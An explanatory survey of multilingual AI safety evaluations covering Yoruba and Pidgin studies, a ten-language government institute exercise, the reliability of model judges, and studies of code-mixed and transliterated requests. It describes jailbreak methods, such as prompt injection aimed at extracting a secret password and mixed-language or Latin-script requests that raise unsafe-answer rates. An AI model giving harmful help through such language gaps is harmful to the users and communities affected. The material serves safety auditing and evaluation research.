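Model B looks slightly safer in the first row and clearly less safe in the second. The 30 requests that Model B failed in English are probably the hardest ones, and the first calculation removes them from Model B's test but leaves them in Model A's, which penalises Model A for having been safe in English. Using only the shared requests fixes this, but it drops the hard requests and makes the result depend on which other models are in the study.

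This makes the study a poor basis for choosing between models, but it is better evidence that the problem is widespread, since even the lowest mean rate was above 20%.

Welo Data nevertheless publishes a leaderboard on its evaluations page, covering nine models in 51 languages. The company reports that every model was less safe outside English. However, it chose the 50 requests to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages, and gave priority to the low-resource languages with the largest gaps. A test built this way can be used to compare models on hard cases, but it will exaggerate the typical gap. The English rates are also imprecise because each comes from only 50 answers. Five unsafe answers out of 50, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 21%. The company publishes uncertainty intervals and advises readers to treat models whose intervals overlap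 as tied.

### Native speakers judge Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Anyanwu and colleagues studied only three languages, so they could examine each answer much more closely. About 42 million people speak Yoruba, mostly in Nigeria, Benin and Togo. Nigerian Pidgin is a creole that takes much of its vocabulary from English, and Nigerians use it widely in everyday conversation.

The researchers assembled 400 English requests, with 100 in each of four categories: hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 from existing English test sets, replacing general references with Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and materials. They wrote the other 228 to cover harms the existing sets missed, such as false claims about Nigerian elections. A native speaker translated the requests into Pidgin, and a linguist corrected Google Translate's Yoruba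 translations.

Each model answered every request once in each language, which gave 7,200 answers. Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful, was helpful, and showed that the model had understood the request. A third person settled disagreements. The two speakers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, and they disagreed about harm on fewer than 5% of answers in every language. The published rates come from a 30% sample, or 120 answers per model in each language.

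The gap here is the unsafe-answer rate in Yoruba or Pidgin minus the rate in English, so a positive gap means the model was less safe in the Nigerian language. The comprehension rate is the share of answers that showed the model understood the request.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Yoruba | Unsafe, Pidgin | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
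| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |

GPT-4o Mini had the largest positive gap, at 23 percentage points in Yoruba. It refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba. Because it understood most of the Yoruba requests, this was a clear failure to apply a rule that it often followed in English. With 120 answers in each language, the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points either way, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

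Compared with English, the unsafe-answer rate rose for four of the six models in Pidgin. In Yoruba it rose for only two and fell for the other four, so by this measure alone, most of the models were safer in Yoruba than in English. Anyanwu and colleagues summarise their results as a rise for most models in the Nigerian languages, but this is true only of Pidgin.

### Incomprehension mistaken for safety

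Aya 101 shows why those lower rates are misleading. Cohere trained this model on 101 languages, including Yoruba. Its unsafe-answer rate was 60% in English and 25% in Yoruba, but it refused none of the Yoruba requests and understood only 28% of them. Some of its answers were stock phrases unrelated to the request.

If all of Aya's harmful answers came from requests it understood, about 89% of the answers that showed understanding were harmful in Yoruba, compared with 88% in English. On that assumption, Aya was no safer in Yoruba and only understood fewer requests.

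Qwen3 32B had an unsafe-answer rate of 1% in Yoruba, the lowest in the study, but it understood only 8% of the requests and refused 1%. An automatic grader that recorded only whether an answer was harmful would have ranked Qwen as the safest model in Yoruba.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only one of the six models with good evidence of safety in Yoruba. It understood 92% of the requests, refused 55% and gave harmful answers to 6%. Grok's rate of unsafe answers in Bengali also remained low after a check of whether it had understood the requests, but a model did that check rather than native speakers.

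Pidgin gives a fairer test of the other models, because all of them except GPT-4o Mini understood it much better than Yoruba. Qwen's unsafe-answer rate rose from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 16% to 31%. Models that understood Pidgin better also tended to give fewer unsafe answers, with a correlation of −0.76. In Yoruba the correlation was weak and positive, at 0.25. Six models are too few to draw firm conclusions from either correlation, but the difference is what one would expect if models gave fewer unsafe answers in Yoruba because they didn't understand it well.

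The gap in Pidgin also depended on the type of harm. Averaged over the six models, the unsafe-answer rate for harmful instructions was 27% in both English and Pidgin. In Pidgin, the rate was highest for cultural stereotypes, at 44%. Under the rules for that category, annotators counted both negative and overly positive generalisations about a group as harmful. Many of the answers counted as unsafe are therefore less dangerous than help with a weapon, although they may matter a great deal in a country with ethnic tensions.

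*The Language Barrier* (2024) had already measured comprehension separately, reporting how often answers were harmful and how often models followed the request in 19 languages, including Hausa and Igbo. In low-resource languages, more answers were harmful and fewer followed the request. Newer models can still fail to follow requests in some languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that the open model Apertus-70B had an unsafe-answer rate of 9.0% in Amharic and 20.6% in Bulgarian. But Apertus got stuck repeating itself on most of the Amharic requests, so the Amharic figure covers only the minority of answers that could be graded. It does not show that Apertus is safer in Amharic.

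### What the comprehension rate misses

The comprehension rate also has problems. GPT-4o Mini was rated as understanding 50% of the requests in English and 72% in Yoruba, which is not believable for a model trained mostly on English. Its refusals probably explain this. GPT-4o Mini refused far more often in English, and a short stock refusal gives an annotator no sign that the model understood the request. Gemini refused 69% of the English requests and still scored 98% for comprehension, perhaps because its refusals mentioned what the user had asked for. If so, the comprehension rate partly measures how much detail a model includes in its refusals.

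Refusals cannot explain the low scores of Aya, Qwen and the two Llama models in Yoruba, because these models refused almost nothing in that language. But auditors should not use the comprehension rate to compare models that refuse in different styles. Sorting answers into refusals, harmful answers, harmless but relevant answers, and nonsense would be more informative.

Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8%, so some of its harmful answers must have been to requests it did not understand. Anyanwu and colleagues found that this model sometimes repeated the request word for word. If the request contained an ethnic slur, the annotators could reasonably have marked the repetition as harmful. Repeating a slur is a different failure from agreeing to write hate speech, and safety training may not fix it.

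The six models were released between early 2024 (Aya 101) and spring 2025 (Qwen3 32B), so their rates describe older models. Current models may understand Yoruba far better. Because misunderstanding a prompt can keep a model from giving an unsafe answer, a newer model could give more unsafe answers in Yoruba than an older one with the same safety training. Larger resources for testing this are now available, including *AfriGuard* (2026), which provides safety data in ten African languages and used human reviewers throughout its construction.

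### A small benchmark for four West African languages

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The model refused about 90% of requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Igala has about two million speakers, and safety tests rarely include it.

The apparently large drop is based on only 14 requests in each language, so a single answer moves the rate by seven percentage points. Faruna also wrote the English requests bluntly and gave the others a cultural setting, which may have caused part of the drop. Faruna argues that language was the main factor, but the main comparison changes language and setting together.

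The grading may also exaggerate the gap. The program searched for standard English refusal phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as harmful help. It also treated any answer under 20 words as a likely refusal, so it could count short nonsense as safe. Anyanwu and colleagues avoided the first problem by also searching for Yoruba and Pidgin phrases and having people confirm the results.

Faruna also proposes a measure called refusal centroid drift, which is 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate in the other language to the refusal rate in English. For Igala this should be 1 − 35/90, or about 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, which is the difference between 90% and 35%, and it makes the same error for the other three languages. Despite its name, the measure uses only refusal rates and gives no direct evidence about what happens inside the model. LSR is a reasonable start on languages that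 few people have tested, but its percentages are too uncertain to rank the languages.

### One model with opposite gaps

Results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice of requests can matter. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, the model was much less safe in English than in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the same model on 75 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, and found it safer in English. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and five to eight in each of five other languages, including Yoruba.

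The two studies found similar rates of unsafe answers in Yoruba, 11% in one and between 7% and 11% in the other. Their English rates were very different, at 34% and zero. Llama had probably learned to refuse the kind of request in HarmBench, but not the Nigerian insults, stereotypes and political claims that Anyanwu and colleagues added. The grading also differed, since the HarmBench test used a small model as judge and did not measure comprehension. An auditor who saw only one of these studies could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which language is safer.

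Migone's approach can show that safety in English often fails to carry over to other languages, and identify languages that need a closer look. But it cannot show whether a low rate in one of the 78 languages means that a model recognised the harm or could not read the request. Native speakers can tell the difference, but the Nigerian study's results apply only to two languages and to harms chosen for Nigeria, so they do not show how the same models would behave in Igbo or Hausa.

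The two approaches could be combined at a modest scale. Native speakers could read 30 answers in each of Migone's 78 languages, or 2,340 answers per model, compared with the 2,160 answers behind the Nigerian study's published rates. Thirty answers are too few to measure a gap precisely, but plenty to tell a model that understands 92% of requests from one that understands 8%. Finding qualified readers for all 78 languages would be harder, since Anyanwu and colleagues had trouble finding enough annotators even for Yoruba.

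## Ten languages tested by government institutes

Governments can find qualified readers in more languages than most research groups can. Several have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and in early 2025 a network of them ran a joint test in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the work, and the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the European Union took part through their own institutes or government offices. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They present the safety scores as only indicative, because they wanted to develop a common way of testing safety across languages and to see whether a model judge could replace human readers.

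### From translation to human review

The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two open-weight models from 2024. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In the published results, the institutes call the models A and B without revealing which is which. The full test set had 699 prompts in five harm categories.

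| Harm category | Prompts | Source dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | CyberSecEval Prompt Injection (Meta) |
| Privacy | 148 | AILuminate (100), AnswerCarefully (48) |
| Intellectual property | 100 | AILuminate (MLCommons) |
| Violent crime | 100 | AILuminate |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | AILuminate |

MLCommons is an industry consortium, and AnswerCarefully comes from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Jailbreaking here means trying to make a model ignore its earlier instructions, for example so that it reveals a password it should keep secret. Some prompts in the set are harmless.

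The institutes first translated the prompts into the nine languages other than English, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. They used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set. Singapore then ran both models in all ten languages using Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. A third model judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and didn't help with the harm. For the jailbreaking prompts, it checked a specific condition, such as whether the answer revealed the password.

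Finally, each institute's annotators read the answers in their own languages and noted where they disagreed with the judge. The human label replaced the judge's in those cases, so the published acceptability rates do not depend on the judge's accuracy.

Singapore also wrote the annotation guide and built the tool that calculated the scores. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no record of Kenya or Canada running any models, although Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and Canada annotated those in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The people best placed to notice grading errors in these languages therefore had little control over the grading tools.

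### Acceptable answers by language and harm

Averaged across languages, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Most languages, including high-resource ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, scored slightly below English, but every language was within about 10% to 15% of the English result. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language.

The models were weakest against jailbreaking, especially outside English. Japan's institute reports that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Korea's institute found 127 cases in which the English and Korean answers differed in substance. In 98 of them the attack worked only in Korean, and in the other 29 it worked only in English.

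Much of the overall lag may come from jailbreaking. In French, the average gap was only about one percentage point, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse than in English on jailbreaking. This was partly offset by results 6 to 8 points better on part of the privacy set. Canada's institute found no meaningful gap between Cantonese and English, but its Cantonese test had only 148 prompts, all on privacy or intellectual property. It therefore didn't cover jailbreaking, where the gaps in other languages were largest.

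Privacy was the category in which English did worse. Its acceptability rate was about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and about 14 points below for Model B, or roughly 12 and 21 answers out of 148. Comparing English with the best of several languages also exaggerates the difference, because the top score usually reflects some luck. Still, Zhang and colleagues also found models that did worst in English, so the result is not isolated.

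Differences between annotators may explain part of the privacy gap. One English annotator marked an answer unacceptable because the model asked for more details about a student instead of refusing to discuss her exam results. Another annotator might have accepted it. Vij and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, so differences in human judgment could account for up to a fifth.

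The scores come from a single run in each language, although Singapore first repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese and found the results consistent enough. Scores on small subsets need particular caution. On AnswerCarefully, one model scored 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer out of 48. Both models are more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the findings about translation and grading are more likely to still apply.

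### Cantonese prompts and Mandarin answers

Cantonese is mainly spoken and has no standard written form. It shares much of its vocabulary with Mandarin but differs in grammar, and its speakers can easily tell the two apart in writing. The test used Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters. Both models seemed to understand the prompts but rarely answered entirely in Cantonese.

| Language of the answer | One model | The other model |
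|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 3% |
| Mandarin | 42% | 43% |
| Mixed Cantonese and Mandarin | 7% | 42% |

By these figures, at most 1% of one model's answers and 12% of the other's could have been fully in Cantonese. One model also answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and in Japanese the rate on AILuminate reached 62%. Such a test shows how a model responds to a request in Telugu, but gives much less evidence of what it would write in Telugu. A user who can't read English might also get no benefit from a well-reasoned refusal in English.

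Some answers were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood. Canada's annotator marked many Telugu answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise for unusual cases, but concluded that future tests should have separate labels for nonsense, off-topic answers and mixed languages.

### Correcting machine translations

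Canada's institute translated the prompts into Cantonese and Farsi by machine and then had a person correct them, a process called post-editing. It used a translator built into Excel to keep the prompts secure. The Cantonese drafts needed extensive corrections because the software often produced Mandarin or used simplified characters. Someone who read only Mandarin might well have missed those errors.

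A single-word error can also change what a prompt tests. A prompt about forging handwriting became milder in Malay because the translation used a neutral word for copying, which could make a model look less safe in that language. In another prompt, the English word "Hello" became "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" was not an English word. This error could make the model look overcautious. Singapore's annotators suggested agreeing in advance on a list of important verbs and nouns for each language so that their tone stays the same.

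Other problems remain even after careful editing. The translation rules required people's names to stay in their original form, so a Farsi prompt could contain English names written in the opposite direction to the rest of the text. The Farsi prompts were also formal, although people may write to a chatbot informally. Some prompts were translated from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so any mistakes in the first translation carried over into the second. A Cantonese prompt about copying a poem failed as a test because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

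The network's next exercise, on AI agents that use software tools, had the same difficulty. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that most countries again started from machine translation. Translators now had to keep names consistent between each task and the code the agent would use. If they missed one, a tool could fail, and the agent might do no harm only because it could not finish the task.

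### Disagreement between the judge and human readers

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the first summary of the exercise, reports that the judge and the human readers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Before people checked them, the judge's scores had looked fairly similar across languages.

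| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Resource tiers do not explain this order, since Japanese did worst and Kiswahili was among the best. But the languages were not all tested on the same prompts. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language tested on them, and the Cantonese test had none. The French figure is also hard to interpret, because France's own section reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable and more disagreement on whether they were refusals.

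The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained the practical requirements and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reader rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test. In a Telugu case, the judge accepted step-by-step help with an unauthorised advertisement because the answer ended with a short ethics section.

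The human reviewers had not fully settled whether a disclaimer makes a harmful answer acceptable. The report's examples treat a brief warning followed by harmful content as unacceptable. But the Cantonese annotator understood the guidelines to allow an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a disclaimer, and questioned that rule. Some of the apparent judge errors may therefore reflect unclear instructions. Korea's four reviewers also disagreed on several answers and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

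Indirect refusals cause a different grading problem. In Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean, models often avoided saying "I can't help with that", which the institutes link to politeness norms. A model might explain the legal issues and suggest a lawful alternative without saying it was refusing. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer.

In Japan's results, human readers found 152 refusals among 400 AILuminate answers from one model, while the judge found 67. The judge marked all the refusals it missed as acceptable, so these errors did not affect the acceptability rate, but they would have cut the measured refusal rate from 38% to 17%. An audit that counts every answer without a clear refusal as harmful help would greatly overstate the amount of harmful help in languages where models refuse indirectly.

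### High agreement with many missed violations

Japan's institute also published enough detail to show which unacceptable answers the judge caught. The table covers both models on the same 400 prompts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

| Japanese answers on AILuminate | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to human readers | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers the judge caught | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
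| Acceptable answers the judge wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge agreed with people on 95% of Model 2's answers but missed almost two thirds of the unacceptable ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise found that when most verdicts are the same, raw agreement can make judges look much more consistent than they are.

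True disagreement may be somewhat higher, because Japan's annotators could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have nudged them towards agreeing. In the agent exercise, the network kept the verdicts on a separate sheet, and Seah and colleagues found much higher disagreement, at 15% to 36% for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other. Those tasks were also harder to grade, so the separate sheet cannot explain the whole increase. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the best languages in the earlier exercise, so a judge that works well in a language on one test may not do so on another.

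Judges sometimes err towards strictness. Both judges in the agent exercise were usually more lenient than people, but they were stricter in Mandarin. In the ten-language exercise, the judge also wrongly flagged some acceptable Kiswahili answers, which it never did in the Japanese sample. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after the agent exercise, so the network has not yet shown whether newer judges do better.

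### Other tests of multilingual judges

Research outside the network gives mixed results. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five models judged consistently across 25 languages. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several sets of verdicts, averaged only about 0.3, and agreement was particularly low for low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor training on more languages directly improved consistency. The study does not measure how often a judge is wrong about harmful requests, because its five tasks went beyond safety and consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

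Comparisons with people are often more encouraging. On safety answers in South Asian languages, *IndicSafe* (2026) found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.63 between GPT-4o and human annotators, and many of the disagreements were on borderline cases. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell when a model had agreed to write misinformation. Their agreement with people was typically above 85%, but lower and more variable in Igbo. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement above 92% across ten languages. These results are good evidence that some multilingual judges are useful, but a high average can hide poor agreement in one language, and the Japanese results show that a judge can agree with people 95% of the time and still miss many violations.

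Automated judges can disagree in high-resource languages too. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the same answers to the 315 MultiJail requests. In English, GPT-4o found 9 unsafe answers and Claude found 8. In Korean they found 34 and 49, so the unsafe-answer rate was about 11% or 16% depending on the judge. In Swahili their counts of unsafe answers were close, at 129 and 133, but GPT-4o classed 94 answers as invalid and Claude classed 71.

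Researchers often don't check model judges in the languages where checks are most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings …* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some did this for only a subset of the languages they used. One paper built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight did not check the judge, and three of those judged answers in low-resource languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends validating judges separately for each language and cultural context.

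### Correcting the unsafe-answer rate

An auditor who knows how often a judge errs can correct the unsafe-answer rate it produces. Two numbers are needed. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. The judge's flags include the unsafe answers it catches and the safe answers it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

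Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for diagnostic and screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Their version measures the rate of correct answers instead of unsafe ones, so sensitivity and specificity swap places.

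Suppose a judge flags 6% of a model's answers in each of two languages. Its specificity is 0.99 in both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 in the first language and 0.60 in the second. For 1,000 answers in each language, the numbers would be:

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers the judge catches | about 51 | about 51 |
| Safe answers it wrongly flags | about 9 | about 9 |
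| Unsafe answers it misses | about 3 | about 34 |
| Observed rate | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| True rate | 5.3% | 8.5% |

The judge's figures show no gap between languages, but the true gap is more than three percentage points. A judge that misses more in one language can hide the difference an audit is meant to find.

False alarms matter even more when unsafe answers are rare. If specificity in the first language were 0.95 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate would fall from 5.3% to 1.1%, because most of the flags would be mistakes. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than one, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the judge flags nothing, no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no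 limit on the true rate without separate human data.

The auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of answers, which adds uncertainty. In the example above, suppose people had labelled 50 unsafe and 200 safe answers in each language. The method in Lee and colleagues would give corrected rates of about 5.3% plus or minus 2 points and 8.5% plus or minus 4 points. The auditor still could not be confident that the two languages differed.

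If the true rate is 8.5%, people would also have to read about 590 randomly chosen answers to find 50 unsafe ones. Their labels alone would estimate the rate to within about 2 points, which is more precise than the corrected judge's estimate. The judge can still help if the auditor starts from the human rate and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on other answers. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the labelled answers are not typical of the rest.

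The correction saves more work if an auditor can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for later models. This assumes that the rates are the same for each model's answers, and the Japanese figures cast some doubt on that. The judge flagged 2.75% of Model 2's answers as unacceptable. Correcting this with the sensitivity measured on Model 1 gives 5.4%, while human readers found 7.5%. Model 2 gave only 30 unacceptable answers, so the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. An auditor reusing old error rates would still be wise to have people check a new sample in each language.

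## Requests that mix languages or scripts

The government institutes tested each language separately, but many people mix languages or write their language in another script. Hindi speakers add English words, Filipinos move between Tagalog and English, and Arabic speakers often type Arabic in Latin letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers had sent to a maternal health organisation in India. In a sample of 3,153 messages, 56% were in Nepali or an Indian language written in Latin letters. Among Hindi messages the share was about 82%, so an audit that tested Hindi only in its own script, Devanagari, would have missed the way most of them were written.

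Messages can depart from a single standard language in several ways:

| Term | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code-switching (or code-mixing) | Using two or more languages within one message | Hindi with English, Tagalog with English |
| Transliteration | Writing a language in a different script | Hindi in Latin letters; Arabizi, an informal way of typing Arabic in Latin letters and numerals |
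| Dialect | A regional or social variety of a language | Egyptian Arabic, Levantine Arabic, Bavarian |
| Creole | A language with its own grammar that grew out of contact between other languages | Haitian Creole, Nigerian Pidgin |

The categories overlap. Informal Hindi-English messages are mostly written in Latin letters, according to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), so they involve both code-switching and transliteration. Researchers also disagree about how to classify some varieties. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of image generators, lists Singlish as an English dialect but describes it as a creole, while *LionGuard 2* (2025) calls it a code-mixed form of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

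### Ten languages in one test

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) is the main early test of mixed requests. The researchers aimed to measure safety and multilingual understanding together. They had GPT-4o write a mixed version of each of MultiJail's 315 requests, drawing on English and the nine languages in that set. The average request contained nearly eight languages. They tested ten models on the mixed requests and, for six of them, compared the results with those for single-language requests. GPT-4o graded whether each answer was unsafe, whether it contained a refusal and whether it showed understanding.

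| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Javanese | Unsafe, mixed | Understood, English | Understood, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 97% | 78% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 90% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% | 91% | 70% |
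| Average | 14.2% | 26.0% | 30.4% | 93% | 74% |

The paper's headline claim is that mixed requests succeeded 46.7% more often than English ones. Its own results show a larger increase, with the average unsafe-answer rate more than doubling. Qwen's rate on the mixed requests was also 46.7%, so the headline may present a rate as an increase by mistake.

Much of the increase occurred without mixing. Requests in Javanese alone had an average rate of 26.0%, only about four points below the rate for mixed requests, and Claude did worse on the Javanese requests than on the mixed ones.

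The unsafe rates for English also look too high. The grader marked 14% of GPT-4o's answers to the English requests unsafe, but 99% of the answers contained a refusal, so nearly all the answers marked unsafe must have contained one. Deng and colleagues found GPT-4 unsafe on under 1% of the same requests. A stricter grader probably explains much of the difference, so the comparison between languages is more useful than the absolute rates.

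### A possible peak at four languages

Song, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Blending*, tested whether the number of languages matters. They used 120 openly harmful requests and three groups of languages, and increased the number of languages in each group from two to six. With English alone, the unsafe-answer rate was 1.7% for GPT-3.5 and zero for GPT-4o. Averaged over the three groups, the mixed results were:

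| Languages in the mix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.6% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 45.9% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 48.2% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 47.4% | 16.0% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the rate peaks at around four languages. They suggest that with two languages the models still recognised some of the harm and refused. With more than five, the models had trouble with the request itself, and GPT-3.5 sometimes translated it instead of answering.

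The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a peak is weak. The highest rate came at three, four or five languages, depending on the group. GPT-4o's averages for three, four and five languages differ by less than one answer in 120. Adding a language also changes which languages are in the mix. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, the rate kept rising up to ten languages.

The two studies also measured different things. Song and colleagues translated the answers into English and scored them with Perspective API. This tool rates how toxic a text is, so it could miss harmful instructions written in polite language. They also controlled the language of the answers, so their rates do not isolate the effect of a mixed request.

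### Bengali in three written forms

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and few people write in four languages at once, let alone eight. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test on newer models. They tested the same requests in Bengali script, in Latin letters, and in Bengali mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Some requests were offensive but did not ask for harmful help, so the right response was a useful answer. The models' answers to these requests give a rough check on whether they understood each form.

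| Model | Unsafe, Bengali script | Unsafe, mixed | Unsafe, Latin letters | Suitable answers to offensive requests, Bengali script | Suitable answers to offensive requests, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 23% | 30% | 76% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% | 41% | 41% | 82% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37% | 37% | 41% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 48% | 53% | 85% | 84% |
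| Command A+ | 32% | 35% | 18% | 71% | 25% |
| TigerLLM | 40% | 35% | 22% | 76% | 33% |

Mixing made little difference: the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 35.8% to 36.6%. Latin letters had a larger effect on four of the six models, whose unsafe-answer rate rose from about 36% in Bengali script to 41% in Latin letters. The average across all six was slightly lower in Latin letters, at 34.0%, because Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model specialised in Bengali, gave far fewer unsafe answers. These two probably failed to understand many of the messages, since they also gave far fewer suitable answers to the offensive requests.

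These rates count any degree of help, and only 5% to 22% of answers gave material or direct assistance. Software produced the mixed and Latin-letter versions, and nobody checked them by hand. The mixed versions kept the remaining Bengali words in Bengali script, so the study did not test mixed messages written entirely in Latin letters.

*IndicJR* (2026) found that, across 12 models, harmful requests succeeded 77% of the time in Bengali script, 57% in mixed script and 41% in Latin letters. The lower rates could also occur because models understand mixed script and Latin letters poorly, as seems to have happened with Command A+ and TigerLLM.

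The apparent effect of mixing also depends on which language the mixed requests are compared with. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) compared them with English requests, and the unsafe-answer rate rose from 37% to 69% for a small Phi model and from 75% to 84% for Llama 3.1 8B. Kabir and colleagues compared mixed requests with Bengali ones and found almost no change. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a test of truthfulness, compared mixed Hindi and English with each language alone. Llama 3.1 gave faithful answers 86% of the time in English but only 24% of the time in both Hindi and the mix, so with the English comparison alone, the whole drop could have been wrongly attributed to mixing.

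An auditor studying users who write in Hindi and English could test each request in four forms: English, Hindi in Devanagari, Hindi in Latin letters, and a Hindi-English mix in Latin letters. Comparing the model's responses across these forms would separate the effects of language, script and mixing.

### Weak safety or poor understanding

In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) examined why models refuse less often when a request is in Latin letters. Bin Safi gave ten open models of up to 27 billion parameters the same harmful requests in different scripts, then used a model judge to sort the answers.

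| Form of the request | Refusal | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
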